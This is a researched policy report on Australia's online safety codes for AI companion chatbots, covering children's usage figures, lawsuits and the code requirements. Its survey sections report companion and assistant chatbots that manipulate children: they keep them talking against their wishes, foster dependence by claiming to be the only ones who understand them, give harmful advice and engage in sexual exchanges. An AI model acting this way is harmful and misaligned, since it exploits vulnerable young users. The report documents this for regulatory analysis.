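# Australia's Online Safety Rules and AI Companions

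## AI companions and the Australian regulator

An AI companion is a chatbot that people build or use to simulate a personal relationship with a friend, a romantic partner or a role-play character. Character.AI, Replika, Chai and Nomi are among the better-known apps. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, is responsible for children's safety on these services and gets her powers from the Online Safety Act 2021. The name eSafety refers to both the Commissioner and her office. Since March 2026, companion companies serving Australians have had enforceable duties about what their chatbots may produce for users under 18. Few other countries have comparable rules.

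Online safety law developed around posts. Someone complains about an image or a comment, and the regulator orders the platform to take it down. This works because a post has an author and a web address, and everyone who opens it sees the same thing. Little of this applies to an AI companion, which generates each reply for one user in a private conversation and may well give a different answer to another user who types the same words. By the time a parent or an official sees a bad reply, the child has already read it, and deleting it doesn't prevent the next one. A regulator who wants to govern outputs therefore has to govern the system that produces them, and judge it by what it tends to produce. eSafety takes this view of its own rules, and its factsheet *Age-Restricted Material Codes* describes them as aimed at systemic failures, not individual incidents.

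### How a companion app works

The app is built on a base model, a large language model trained on a great deal of text to predict how a passage continues. The rest of the app supplies a fixed name, a consistent personality and a record of past conversations, which the base model lacks on its own.

When a user sends a message, the app assembles a longer passage for the model, most of which the user never sees. The passage usually opens with a character prompt, which is a set of written instructions about who the character is, how it talks and what it is to the user (a jealous boyfriend, say, or a patient older sister). The app then adds notes from its memory, followed by the recent conversation and the new message. The model continues the passage, picking each word from a range of probable ones, and the app displays the result as the character's reply. Filters can screen both the user's message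 and the model's output. Afterwards the app may store something from the exchange for next time.

People who design AI companions treat character and memory as functional parts of the system. *Mikasa* (2026), a paper on a companion inspired by Japanese fan culture, argues that character design is functional rather than decorative, and recommends a consistent personality and a clearly defined relationship with the user. In *ZifaMem*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) judge a companion by its "emotional continuity", meaning whether it keeps track of who it is, what the user prefers and how the relationship has felt. That is a reasonable engineering goal, but it also means that a companion that works as intended will become harder to leave the longer somebody uses it.

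AI companions also have engagement features, including notifications, voices, avatars, paid tiers and the tone of their replies. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) describes companions as highly affirming and sycophantic, with characters that either the company or its users create.

The operator of an AI companion controls its memory, filters, sign-up process and engagement features. It also decides whether to test the system before release and whether to show a crisis line when a user mentions suicide. The operator chooses the base model, but if it rents the model from another developer, it can do little about the training. It has partial control over characters written by users. A published character description is much like an ordinary post, and the platform can remove it in the same way. The operator can also make a given kind of reply from the character more or less likely,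 but it cannot review the replies in advance because the model generates them during the conversation.

A company can also withdraw its product from a group of users. Character.AI did so in late 2025, when it announced that under-18s could no longer hold back-and-forth conversations with its chatbots.

### How many Australian children use them

*Talking to machines* (Herbert, Lister and colleagues, 2026) reports the best figures, from a survey of 1,950 children aged 10 to 17 that eSafety ran between 2 February and 4 March 2026. It found that 78% had used an AI assistant, a chatbot marketed as a practical tool, such as ChatGPT or Gemini. Only 8% had ever used a companion, and 4% had done so in the previous four weeks. Australia has roughly 2.5 million children of that age, so 8% is about 200,000. Character.AI was the most popular companion, at 5%, ahead of Anima and Chai at 2% each.

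An earlier, more widely cited figure comes from October 2025, when eSafety announced legal notices to four companion companies. eSafety said Character.AI reportedly had nearly 160,000 monthly active users in Australia as of June that year, but gave no source or breakdown by age. The figure is not directly comparable with the survey's 5%, which works out at about 125,000 children who had ever tried the app, perhaps only once.

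Among children with a diagnosed mental health condition, 17% had used an AI companion, compared with 7% of children with no disability or diagnosis. Among teenagers who described themselves as gay, lesbian, bisexual or otherwise not straight, 27% had used one, compared with 8% of straight teenagers, though the first group had only 96 members. Six of the eleven companion apps that the researchers listed were for adults only under their own terms of use. About a quarter of the companion users, or 2% of all the children, had used one of those six. Among parents whose children had used an assistant, 85% knew about it, compared with 43% of parents whose children had used a companion.

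The data on frequency of use are less helpful, because most of the questions covered assistants and companions together. One in five users of either kind of tool used it at least daily. In the published survey, that figure covers use for any purpose, including homework, although UTS links it to daily advice on health and feelings.

The survey finding with the most awkward consequences for regulation is that far more Australian children have used a general-purpose assistant for something personal than have used an AI companion that way. Of the 78% of children who had used an assistant, half had used it for advice on their health or on what to do in a situation, to talk about feelings, for role play, or for company. Of the 8% who had used a companion, 45% reported such uses, though Herbert and colleagues suspect that some children were reluctant to admit them or that the questionnaire missed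 some. These shares amount to 39% of all children for assistants and under 4% for companions.

Assistant users were more likely to want advice (46%, against 28% of companion users), and companion users were more likely to want social contact such as chatting, role play or flirting (43%, against 28% of assistant users), although the companion figures rest on fewer than 100 children. *Systematizing LLM Persona Design*, a technical survey of the field, makes a similar distinction, sorting applications along one axis from emotional companionship to functional help. But children use both kinds of app for both purposes, so a law that applied only to apps marketed as companions would miss most of the conversations it was meant to cover.

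Researchers at Adelaide University surveyed almost 2,000 Australians aged 16 to 18 in early 2026. Xinhua's *Australian teens more likely to disclose online sexual harm to AI chatbots* (2026) reports that 18.7% of those who had suffered online sexual abuse had told an AI about it, while 13.2% had told a teacher, doctor, counsellor, police officer or helpline. The study covers AI in general, not companions in particular. It still complicates the case for simply shutting children out, since some of them had told a chatbot what they had not told any professional. The researchers want young people to be able to report abuse through routes they can reach from AI tools.

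All of the eSafety figures come from a non-random sample. The researchers recruited children through their parents from a commercial online panel, and used quotas and weights to match the population. The answers are also self-reported, and a child who hides a companion app from a parent has some reason to hide it from a survey that arrived through that parent, so the 8% figure may well be too low. Fieldwork happened to end five days before the codes for AI services took effect on 9 March 2026, so the survey is a usable baseline for later changes.

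### Reports of harm, and what they prove

In the same survey, one in five children who had used an assistant or a companion reported at least one potentially inappropriate or harmful interaction. The most common type, which the researchers call control, was reported by 13%: the chatbot tried to keep the child talking when the child wanted to stop (8%), suggested that it alone really understood them (5%), or suggested that they wouldn't be okay without it (4%). Another type, harmful advice, was reported by 6%. Among teenage users, 7% had received nude or sexual images or had a sexual exchange with a chatbot, and the researchers do not know how many of them had asked for it. Again, the answers do not separate companions from assistants. These systematically collected reports establish that such outputs reach Australian children in some quantity, but not how the outputs affected them.

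The most quoted Australian claim rests on weaker evidence than this. In September 2025 the Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, spoke of children as young as 10 spending up to five hours a day talking to companions, at times sexually. eSafety's *New industry codes seek to take on AI chatbots that encourage suicide* includes the remark and describes the reports as anecdotal, but gives neither the number of children nor the source. The 2026 survey measured how often children used these tools, not for how long, so it can't confirm or refute the claim. The five-hour figure is best read as a description of some worrying cases rather than as a measurement.

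The most serious allegations come from the United States. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in early 2024 after months of conversation with characters on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google in October 2024. In September 2025 she told a US Senate subcommittee that the chatbot had engaged her son in sexual role-play, had presented itself as a romantic partner and a licensed psychotherapist, and had not directed him to human help when he confided suicidal thoughts (Garcia, 2025, *Testimony of Megan Garcia*). She blamed the chatbot's design, citing its human-like mannerisms, constant validation, detailed memory and encouragement to keep talking.

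In May 2025 the judge, Anne Conway, had allowed most of the case to go ahead. As The Dispatch explains, a judge ruling on a motion to dismiss assumes that everything the plaintiff alleges is true and asks whether she could then win. Conway held that Garcia had sufficiently alleged that the app was defective and that the defect caused the death. Nobody had yet tested those allegations against evidence, so the ruling did not establish what killed the boy, although campaigners sometimes cite it as if it did.

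Three of her other rulings bear on the layers of the app. She let Garcia pursue Google as a component maker because of allegations that the underlying model began at Google and that Google had helped build it into the product. She declined to hold, at that stage, that the model's output was speech under the US constitution. She also treated Character.AI as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app, such as missing age checks, but not where they concerned the ideas or expressions within it. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a commentary on Eric Goldman's blog, calls the last distinction illusory because nobody can discuss the app's defects without discussing what the app does. That objection seems overstated for a missing age check, which one can describe without quoting any dialogue, but it has real force for memory, flattery or a possessive character, because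 the user meets those design choices only as words on a screen.

The courts will not resolve the point in this case. In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle with Garcia and in four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The terms were not available. The Florida court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The settlement does not establish whether the defendants were liable. When Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, its chief executive cited legal and regulatory pressure among the causes, CBS News reported in *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

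The evidence is solid on children's use of AI companions, fairly good on the kinds of output they encounter, and weak on whether companions cause harm. Children with mental health conditions use companions more, but researchers can't tell why from a survey taken at a single point in time. Companions might make vulnerable children worse, vulnerable children might seek companions out, or both. Herbert and colleagues call their study exploratory and ask for research on longer-term effects. To show causation, researchers would have to follow the same children over time, or compare similar children with and without access.

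Australia's rules apply to defined kinds of material, such as pornography or encouragement of self-harm, which the country already keeps from children in films and games. eSafety can act without proving that a particular conversation harmed a particular child.

### What the Online Safety Act divides up

Under the Act, industry associations draft codes for their own sectors, and the Commissioner registers a code if she is satisfied that it provides appropriate safeguards for the community. If she isn't, she can write a binding standard instead. Whether a rule applies to a companion depends on the kind of service and material involved.

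eSafety's *Overview of the Phase 2 Industry Codes* (2025) lists eight sections of the online industry. Five of them are social media, search engines, app stores, web hosting and internet providers, and a sixth takes in the makers and suppliers of devices and operating systems. The other two have less obvious names. A relevant electronic service lets users communicate with one another, as messaging apps, dating services and multiplayer games do. A designated internet service is the residual category, covering websites and apps that fit nowhere else. Most stand-alone generative AI services land there, and so a typical companion app does too. The same chatbot added as a feature to a messaging app or a social network would come under the code for that sector.

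The Act defines class 1 and class 2 material by reference to the National Classification Scheme, which rates films, games and publications. The codes and standards regroup these classes into two kinds. Unlawful material (classes 1A and 1B) is the most serious content, such as child sexual exploitation and pro-terror material, and the rules restrict it for everyone. Age-restricted material (classes 1C and 2) is content that adults may see but children should not, mainly pornography, high-impact violence, and material that encourages suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. The Act's definition of "material" includes text, so the codes cover a companion's written replies as well as its pictures.

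These categories fit some of the reported harms better than others. A sexually explicit chat with a 13-year-old is age-restricted material, but a film classifier would not restrict a chatbot's message telling the same child that nobody else understands her, even though control was the most common complaint in eSafety's survey. To address that gap, the lower house has since added chatbots that simulate emotional intimacy and encourage dependence to the bill for a digital duty of care, according to Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions*.

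Australia introduced the rules in stages over three years. The dates below for the codes come from the eSafety overview, and those for the age limit on social media accounts come from eSafety's *Connected curious cautious* (2026).

| Part of the regime | What it deals with | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful Material Codes and Standards, including the DIS Standard for designated internet services | The gravest material, for users of all ages | In stages, December 2023 to December 2024 |
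| Transparency notices under the Basic Online Safety Expectations | Compulsory reports to eSafety on safety measures | Notices to four companion companies in October 2025 |
| Social media minimum age | Accounts held by under-16s on certain platforms | 10 December 2025 |
| Age-Restricted Material Codes for search engines, hosting and internet providers | Children's access to age-restricted material | 27 December 2025; age checks by search engines from 27 June 2026 |
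| The other six Age-Restricted Material Codes, including the one for designated internet services | The same, including outputs of AI companions | 9 March 2026; age checks by app stores from 9 September 2026 |

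## How the industry codes were written

Technology trade associations wrote the Age-Restricted Material Codes, including the passages on AI companions. eSafety could request a code, comment on drafts and accept or refuse the result, but it could not write or amend a code itself. This arrangement, known as co-regulation, is common in Australian communications law. For example, the telecommunications industry writes its own consumer protection code and the communications regulator enforces it.

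### From notice to registration

eSafety describes the procedure in its *Submission to inquiry into the Internet Search Engine Services Online Safety Code* (2025), which it wrote for a Senate committee. The Commissioner sends a notice to associations that represent one section of the industry, asking for a code on particular matters. The associations write a draft, publish it, give the public at least 30 days to comment and consider what people say. They must also consult the Commissioner. She may register the finished code if the consultation took place and she is satisfied that the code provides "appropriate community safeguards" on matters of substantial relevance to the community. Registration makes it enforceable.

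The test leaves much to the eSafety Commissioner's judgement. eSafety interprets it as covering both established and emerging harms, as they stand when she considers the code. On that reading, a code can fail the test because of a product that hardly anyone used when drafting began.

If a code falls short, the eSafety Commissioner can write a binding industry standard instead. Parliament can disallow a standard, ending its legal force, but codes don't face the same scrutiny, according to the July 2025 *eSafety statement regarding industry codes and standards*. An industry association can ask the Administrative Review Tribunal to reconsider the Commissioner's refusal to register a code. The tribunal can't reconsider a decision to register one, so a parent who thinks the Commissioner was too lenient can't appeal there.

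### The codes on unlawful material

eSafety and the associations agreed to deal with the gravest material first. The Commissioner requested codes from all eight sections of the industry on 11 April 2022, according to an explanatory statement on the Federal Register of Legislation (2024). In June 2023 she refused two of them, those for relevant electronic services and designated internet services. The eSafety Commissioner (2023) said that they did not provide appropriate community safeguards. She later singled out their commitments on child sexual abuse material as deficient, in a letter that eSafety released under freedom of information law in its *LOG 129 Document Set* (2025).

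She then wrote standards for both sections, including the DIS Standard. A typical companion app therefore has to follow eSafety's rule on unlawful material and an industry-written rule on age-restricted material. Two parliamentary committees examined the standards, with some effect. Afterwards eSafety published further explanations of how the standards protect end-to-end encryption and treat class 1B material, according to an email in its *LOG 141 Document Set* (2025).

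The search engine code set a precedent for what later happened with companions. After Microsoft and Google announced that they would build generative AI into search, the Commissioner delayed her decision on the draft and sent it back to the associations to rework. She could not write the missing provisions herself, but she could withhold approval until the associations did. She accepted a version with AI protections in September 2023, as eSafety reported in *Search engine code gets green light with new AI protections* (2023).

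### How companions entered the second round

On 1 July 2024 eSafety sent notices for the Age-Restricted Material Codes to five associations. It tasked them with keeping children away from class 1C and class 2 material and giving users of all ages the means to limit their own exposure to it. In a position paper published the same day, it suggested measures for the codes, including age assurance for social media, search engines, app stores and pornography sites.

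The associations submitted preliminary drafts in early October and consulted the public from 22 October to 22 November. In its response, *Submission Draft Phase 2 online safety codes* (2024), the campaign group Digital Rights Watch pointed out that the associations had drafted age assurance rules before the government's $6.5 million trial of the technology.

The finished codes were due on 19 December 2024. On 13 December, the acting Commissioner, Toby Dagg, moved the date to 28 February 2025 for designated internet services, the section that includes most companion apps. The industry wanted time to take account of the under-16 social media law, which Parliament had just passed. Dagg's *Variation Notice* (2024) still required a second preliminary draft by the original date so that eSafety could track progress. The industry submitted seven codes on 28 February and the eighth, for app stores,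 on 27 March after a further extension.

Inman Grant wrote to the associations on 20 April that, in her preliminary view, none of the codes met the test, and she gave them until 20 May to submit revised codes. She summarised her objections a month after the letter in *eSafety receives final draft industry codes to protect children from porn*. The drafts relied largely on parents to switch on protections that she thought should be on by default. Key codes lacked age assurance, so a service might promise special settings for children without knowing which users were children. The drafts also did too little about AI chatbots and companions that simulate sexualised interactions with children.

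In June she registered three codes, for search engines, web hosting and internet providers. None of these is the main code for a companion app. She asked for stronger companion provisions in the remaining codes and said she would move to mandatory standards if the associations did not satisfy her. In the announcement, *eSafety registers three industry codes to protect children from pornography*, she attributed her claim about children spending five hours a day with chatbots to school nurses, but did not say how many children were involved.

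eSafety's own documents show how the companion provisions grew. The initial drafts did not cover harms from companions at all, and the associations added them only after the Commissioner raised concerns. By June 2025 the drafts contained measures for companions, but these did not extend to companion features inside messaging services or social networks. The codes that she registered on 9 September closed that gap. Three of them, for designated internet services, relevant electronic services and the core features of social media, require a service that adds a companion chatbot to assess the risk to children, with further duties that depend on the result.

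This is eSafety's account of its own influence, and it has an interest in making that influence look large, but the dated objections support the account. The registered *Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code* (2025) also still has a header reading "draft in confidence" and the date 26 February 2025, so the associations seem to have amended their February text rather than started again.

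In June, the drafts had rules for stand-alone companion apps, mostly made by companies outside the industry associations, but still had none for companions inside the kinds of service that the associations' own members run. The notice for designated internet services went to four associations, whose members are mostly phone companies, electronics makers and large platforms. One of them, the Digital Industry Group Inc (DIGI), represents Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok. The members that eSafety names as examples include no specialist companion company such as Character.AI or Replika. The drafters may have wanted to protect their members, or they may have treated companions as a problem for the residual category and not thought about the other codes.

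The two rounds ended quite differently:

| | Unlawful material | Age-restricted material |
|---|---|---|
| Notices to industry | April 2022 | July 2024 |
| Codes registered | Six, in June and September 2023 | Nine, in June and September 2025 |
| Codes refused | Two | None |
| Author of the main rule for a typical companion app | eSafety | Industry associations |
| Start of that rule | 22 December 2024 | 9 March 2026 |
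| Time from notice to start | 32 months | 20 months |

The number of codes in the second round rose from eight to nine because the associations split the one for social media in two.

### The argument over industry drafting

eSafety's main argument for co-regulation is that companies know their own systems. Industry bodies can apply that technical understanding when they draft, and the public can then be confident that the industry itself considers the measures feasible. The argument is convincing for search engines and app stores, whose operators belong to the associations. It is weaker for companion apps, although Google, Meta and Microsoft do know a great deal about generative models.

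Speed is another advantage, because no new Act was needed. The companion provisions were registered less than five months after the Commissioner's April objection and took effect six months later. By comparison, the government announced a digital duty of care in 2024, and a Senate committee was still urging it to legislate one in late November 2025. But the process was not quick by the Act's standard, since Parliament had wanted the Commissioner to take reasonable steps to have codes in place within six months and standards within twelve.

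The slow pace of standards also affects the bargaining. In the first round, the standards started about 18 months after the Commissioner refused the two codes they replaced. If she had refused the companion provisions in September 2025 and the replacement standards had taken as long, they would have started in about March 2027, a year later than the provisions did. Her threat to write standards was real, but the associations presumably knew that carrying it out would have left children without the protections for longer.

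Critics of industry-written codes gave evidence to the Senate's Environment and Communications References Committee, which examined the search engine code and the under-16 social media rule in late 2025. Their evidence is in the chapter *Issues regarding the implementation of age assurance measures* of its report. Rys Farthing, a specialist in children's rights policy, said a code does not necessarily produce the strongest safety or privacy outcomes "when you hand industry the pen". She contrasted industry drafting with the planned children's privacy code, which Parliament allowed the Privacy Commissioner to draft. The Digital Media Research Centre at Queensland University of Technology (QUT) argued that self-regulation had repeatedly failed because platforms set standards to suit their commercial interests.

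The industry associations' initial drafts left out companions and put much of the burden on parents, which supports Farthing's view of what industry produced before the regulator objected. QUT's objection fits less well, because the Commissioner refused to accept those drafts, which could have become the rules under self-regulation. However, her veto works only on gaps that she notices and considers serious enough to contest, and it cannot widen the subject of a code. The notices covered only class 1C and class 2 material, so the drafters are not to blame for leaving out emotional manipulation, the problem that children reported most often in eSafety's survey.

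Parliament's small role also troubles critics. In July 2025 the opposition's communications spokeswoman, Melissa McIntosh, asked in a press release whether the Commissioner had gone too far. The Commissioner replied on 1 August that industry codes "are not legislation" and that she could neither draft nor amend them, and she referred further questions about the search engine code to DIGI. The following March the eSafety Commissioner (2026) announced that the Age-Restricted Material Codes "are now law". Both descriptions are defensible, since Parliament never voted on the codes but a company that defies a direction to comply with them can face a penalty of up to $49.5 million.

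The reply to McIntosh was correct about the formal position but understated the Commissioner's influence. Her office had suggested age assurance for search engines in 2024, and in April 2025 she had complained that key codes lacked it. Under co-regulation, a regulator can press for a measure and then describe it as the industry's own, which makes it hard for voters who dislike it to know whom to blame. The associations even hold the copyright in the rules, according to the notice on their *Consolidated Industry Codes of Practice for the Online Industry* (2025).

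Other critics think the regulator asked for too much. *Australian Regulator Takes Aim at Chatbots* (2025), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, argues that evidence of harm from companions in Australia was limited and that a few highly publicised cases may have driven the response. The criticism of the evidence was fair in 2025, because the Commissioner was relying on anecdotes. eSafety did not survey children about companions until February 2026, five months after she registered the codes. The criticism is less persuasive as an argument against registration, because the Act does not require proof of injury.

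### What the Senate committee recommended

The committee received 101 submissions and about 3,400 letters that were apparently part of an organised campaign, according to the *Introduction* to its report. Companions were a minor part of its inquiry, but much of the evidence on oversight applies to them. Jennifer Duxbury of DIGI defended the system. She said the Commissioner can enforce the codes and demand information, and platforms must report their measures to the Commissioner and explain why they are appropriate. Digital Rights Watch replied that eSafety and the industry should not be the final judges of whether the codes succeed, and wanted the human rights and privacy regulators to oversee the codes as well. Away from Keyboard, another submitter, objected that platforms report on their own compliance while nobody systematically checks whether children are any safer. This objection is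 particularly serious for companions, because outsiders cannot see the private conversations where failures would occur.

In late November 2025, the committee made four recommendations in *Complementary and alternate approaches to online safety*. It wanted the government to delay the under-16 rule until June 2026, legislate a digital duty of care, ban platforms from exploiting children's data, and run an education programme for young people. Despite the criticism it had heard, it did not propose that industry stop drafting the codes or that Parliament be given a veto over them.

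The proposed delay did not happen. The Australian Government (2026) only noted the recommendation in its response and said the under-16 rule had taken effect on 10 December. Parliament's *Government Response* (2026) page lists the response under 7 May 2026, two months after the industry's companion provisions took effect.

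## What the codes require of a companion chatbot

The operator of an AI companion in Australia works out its duties in four steps. It identifies which section of the industry its service belongs to, assesses the risk that children will generate certain kinds of material, assigns the service a risk tier for each kind, and applies the measures for that tier. The resulting duties depend on what the chatbot can produce and very little on how it treats the user.

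The definitions are in the Head Terms, the opening part shared by all nine codes. The five trade associations behind the codes (AMTA, the Australian Telecommunications Alliance, CESA, DIGI and IGEA) wrote the Head Terms. Each section of the industry also has a schedule of measures. Stand-alone companion apps usually come under eSafety's *Schedule 6* (2025), the code for designated internet services. eSafety's guidance document *Online Safety Codes and Standards* (December 2025) explains how the regulator interprets these texts.

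### The five restricted categories

The codes restrict five categories of generated material:

| Category | What it covers | Does it cover written replies? |
|---|---|---|
| Online pornography | Specific fetish practices, actual sex between adults, high-impact sexual images and nudity | Mostly not, except descriptions of fetish practices |
| High impact sexually explicit material | High-impact descriptions of sexual activity | Yes |
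| Self-harm material | Encouragement, promotion or instruction for suicide, deliberate self-injury or disordered eating | Yes |
| High impact violence material | Shocking, gratuitous or exploitative images of violence or gore, real or realistic | No |
| Violence instruction material | Encouragement, promotion or instruction for violence meant to kill or seriously injure | Yes |

All five kinds of material trigger the same duties once a service reaches a given tier. Self-harm material includes suicide and disordered eating, so neither has separate rules. Companions mostly produce text, so sexual descriptions and self-harm material matter most. A passage in which a character narrates a murder in gory detail is restricted only if it also encourages or teaches real violence.

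For ordinary chat text, age-restricted material generally means something that Australia's film classifiers would probably rate R18+ or X18+, which is a high threshold. A character that flirts with a 13-year-old, or calls itself her boyfriend, doesn't reach it. Sexual role-play in which one of the characters is a child may be unlawful material, which comes under the separate DIS Standard. The self-harm category also covers only replies that encourage or promote self-harm or give instructions for it. It does not cover a chatbot that merely fails to direct a suicidal child to human help, which was one of Megan Garcia's allegations against Character.AI.

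The Head Terms require each operator to develop a process for sorting material, for example with automated flags, that takes account of how the Classification Board would approach it. Nobody sends chatbot replies to the Board itself. Two companies may sort the same reply differently, and a disagreement with eSafety about one item is not in itself evidence of a breach.

### Which chatbots the codes cover

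The code for designated internet services defines a high impact generative AI service as one that lets users produce material with machine learning models and can generate material in a restricted category. A service is excluded if its controls make the risk of such outputs "immaterial". The definition does not mention relationships, so it can cover assistants and image generators as well as companions.

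The definition for social networks and messaging services is narrower. An "AI companion chatbot feature" must meet the same conditions and also be designed to simulate personal relationships through human-like conversation. A note to the definition contrasts these features with productivity assistants and describes a personal relationship as a friendship or an intimate partnership. On a literal reading, a character that plays a therapist, a teacher or a dead grandmother might not count.

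Much therefore depends on the word "immaterial". eSafety interprets an immaterial risk as one with insignificant consequences or a very low likelihood, though a court could read the word differently. eSafety says the consequences of generating restricted material are almost always significant, so the practical test is likelihood, for which the guidance gives no percentage. eSafety recommends combining safeguards on training data, user prompts and outputs, and considers interactive services such as virtual girlfriend apps more likely to be high-risk.

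An app that falls below this threshold still has to assess the ordinary risk that children will find pornography or self-harm material on it. If that risk is low, it then only has to tell eSafety in writing about changes that would significantly raise or lower the chance of children generating such material. A high impact generative AI service with a low but more than immaterial risk doesn't have to apply any measures, including this one. The associations probably didn't intend to give the riskier service fewer duties.

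The code puts most of the responsibility on the company that runs the app. A developer that rents out its model for other businesses to build on normally counts as an enterprise service, which the code treats as low-risk, so its only duty is to notify eSafety of changes. Under the code's non-binding guidance, an app company that lacks control over a rented model can rely on whatever other safeguards it has.

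Websites where people upload and share AI models face even lighter requirements. Their terms must require customers to obey Australian content law, and they must act on breaches. The codes don't class these sites as high impact generative AI services, even if visitors can run a model on the site and generate restricted material. As a result, a teenager who finds a companion model there may never face an age check.

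### From risk to tier

A service is in Tier 1 for a category of material if there is a high risk that Australian children will use it to generate that material, Tier 2 if the risk is moderate, and Tier 3 if it is low. The operator assesses each of the five categories separately, so an app could be in Tier 1 for sexual descriptions and Tier 3 for violent images. A service whose sole or predominant purpose is to generate one of the categories is automatically in Tier 1 for it. Before the code began, operators could also skip the assessment by assigning themselves Tier 1 and telling eSafety.

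The operator needs a written plan, people with relevant expertise and a record of its reasons. It has to consider, among other things:

- whether it permits the material, and how much of its content the material is likely to make up
- its purpose, functions and terms of use
- the ages of its users, and how many Australians, and how many Australian children, use it each month
- likely changes to the service
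- the safety features it already has.

The code does not weight these factors or define "high" and "moderate". eSafety advises services that fall between two tiers to choose the higher one.

The number of child users is the most awkward of these factors because it helps determine whether a company must check ages, but a company can't know it without checking. An operator with adults-only terms and few self-declared minors could honestly conclude that its risk is low. It could easily be wrong, since eSafety's survey found children using adults-only companions. Under the codes, neither a self-declared age nor a contractual ban counts as age assurance, but the terms of use still count in the risk assessment that comes before it.

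eSafety has some protection against convenient assessments. It can ask any operator for its tier and reasons, and the tier depends legally on the code's criteria, whatever the operator decided. But someone at eSafety has to ask, and then has to disagree with a judgement that involves no numbers.

Operators had until 9 September 2026, six months after the code began, to complete an initial assessment. Until then, a company that eSafety found non-compliant could avoid a breach if it had reasonable grounds, such as the need for major engineering work, and showed that it was working towards compliance.

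### Block the material or check ages

Under the code, a Tier 2 operator's main choice is whether to stop its model from generating restricted material or to restrict access through age assurance. If it chooses the first option, it must have systems that prevent such outputs, and it must test its models regularly and promptly adjust them or add safeguards after a test. If it uses age assurance, it must establish whether users are at least 18, keep children away from the service or the restricted material, and monitor how well the checks work.

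The codes require Tier 1 operators to check ages, but most of them can block restricted outputs instead, because existing safeguards count in the risk assessment. A company that blocks these outputs well enough can move its service down to Tier 2 or Tier 3, or out of the high impact category. The exception is a service that exists to generate restricted material, since it could not block that material without becoming a different product.

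Of the two options, only filtering applies to everyone, so it still protects a 15-year-old who has passed for an adult. But it also blocks material that adults may lawfully see, and some outputs will get past it. Age checks don't restrict what adults can see, but if a check wrongly admits a child, this measure doesn't require a second safeguard.

The choice makes sense for pornography, which society accepts for adults but not for children. It makes much less sense for self-harm, because a Tier 1 operator can satisfy the central measure by checking ages, and the code then does not require it to stop its chatbot from encouraging an adult to starve herself. Most companies would surely want to block such replies for everyone. The code treats the two subjects alike because it takes its categories from a classification scheme built around what children may watch.

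The duty to "prevent" is not absolute. Age assurance is compulsory only where it is technically feasible and reasonably practicable. Under the Head Terms, an operator must be able to show that its steps are reasonable, given the risk, the size and capacity of the business, and rights such as privacy and free expression. In some cases it may be reasonable to take no steps. A restricted reply to a child does not by itself establish a breach, so a parent's screenshot of one is not enough to prove it. This is sensible, since no operator could guarantee every reply.

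Privacy is less of an obstacle to filtering chatbot conversations than to filtering ordinary messages. The codes do not require companies to monitor private communications between end-users, and they define an end-user as a natural person. A conversation with a chatbot has only one end-user, so that limit doesn't appear to stop the codes from requiring companies to filter it.

If a company's filters make the risk immaterial, the company leaves the high impact category and no longer has to test models, employ safety staff or give users a way to report outputs. These duties return if the risk becomes material again, but until then the company has no specific duty to run the tests that would reveal that its filters were getting worse.

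### Reporting, staff, crisis information and review

The other main duties on a stand-alone high impact generative AI service also depend on its tier. Tier 3 services have none of them.

| Duty | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear rules on restricted material, which the operator enforces | Yes | Yes |
| A tool for reporting outputs, with trained staff to handle the reports | Yes, within the app itself | Yes |
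| Enough qualified people to oversee safety | Yes | Yes |
| Public information on how the operator reduces risks to children | Yes | Yes |
| Notice to eSafety of significant changes in risk | Yes | Yes |
| A compliance report if eSafety requests one | Yes | Yes |
| A safety information page with counselling contacts | Yes | No |
| A complaints tool, and referral of unresolved complaints to eSafety | Yes | No |
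| Yearly review of how well the reporting system works | Yes | No |
| A search for safeguards before changes that significantly raise the risk | Yes | No |
| Consultation with safety groups, academics and governments | Yes | No |

A Tier 1 operator only has to provide a place, on or linked to its service, that tells users how to contact counselling and support. It does not have to show a crisis line in the conversation when someone mentions suicide, although the code's non-binding guidance suggests pop-up notices to publicise safety information. The duty applies to a service in Tier 1 for any category. An erotic app therefore has to publish counselling contacts because of its sexual content, while a friendship app in Tier 2 for self-harm does not, even if lonely teenagers are its main users.

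The staffing duty is also loose. The code requires the operator to have "sufficient personnel" with suitable skills, but it does not set a minimum number of staff or the hours they must cover.

User reports are a poor way to find problems in a private chat, because a child who asked for a sexual story has little reason to complain about getting one. The yearly review covers whether the company handled such reports quickly enough, but not what the model produced. Only Tier 2 operators that choose to block must test their models regularly, and the code doesn't define "regularly".

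eSafety could learn more from the compliance reports, which must set out the operator's risk assessment, the steps it has taken and why those steps are appropriate. But no operator of a stand-alone app has to submit one before 9 March 2027, a year after the code began, and after that eSafety can require only one a year from each service. Before that date, eSafety can ask for the risk profile and the reasons for it, and for an explanation of any measure the operator considers infeasible. Operators should keep compliance records for two years.

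The industry associations will coordinate a review of the codes after two years of operation, in March 2028, and every three years after that. They must consider whether new developments have created gaps, consult the public for at least 30 days, and submit any revised code to eSafety for registration.

### Companions inside other services, and app stores

For each service, a company follows only one age-restricted material code, the one closest to the service's predominant purpose. A companion chatbot on a social network therefore comes under eSafety's *Schedule 4* (2025), and one in a messaging app, dating app or multiplayer game comes under eSafety's *Schedule 5* (2025). Under both schedules, the provider assesses the chatbot separately from the rest of the service. The five categories, three tiers and choice between blocking and checking are the same as for stand-alone apps.

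The details differ between codes, sometimes for no obvious reason. Neither schedule's measures for companion features include a compliance report, so large platforms have to report less to eSafety about their chatbots than a small stand-alone app does. Under the messaging code, the relevant risk is that anyone will generate restricted material, whereas the other two codes refer to children. An adult dating service could therefore reach Tier 1 with few child users, although it still has to consider children in its assessment. Workplace messaging and SMS services are exempt from assessing companion features.

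Some of the wording still fits users' posts better than chatbots. The social media code protects the identity of anyone who reports a chatbot's output from "the individual who has been reported", although no individual has been reported in that case. Another of its chatbot measures refers to reporting tools in "measure 7.5", but the numbering in that part stops at 7.4. These mistakes are harmless, but they suggest that the associations adapted older text in a hurry.

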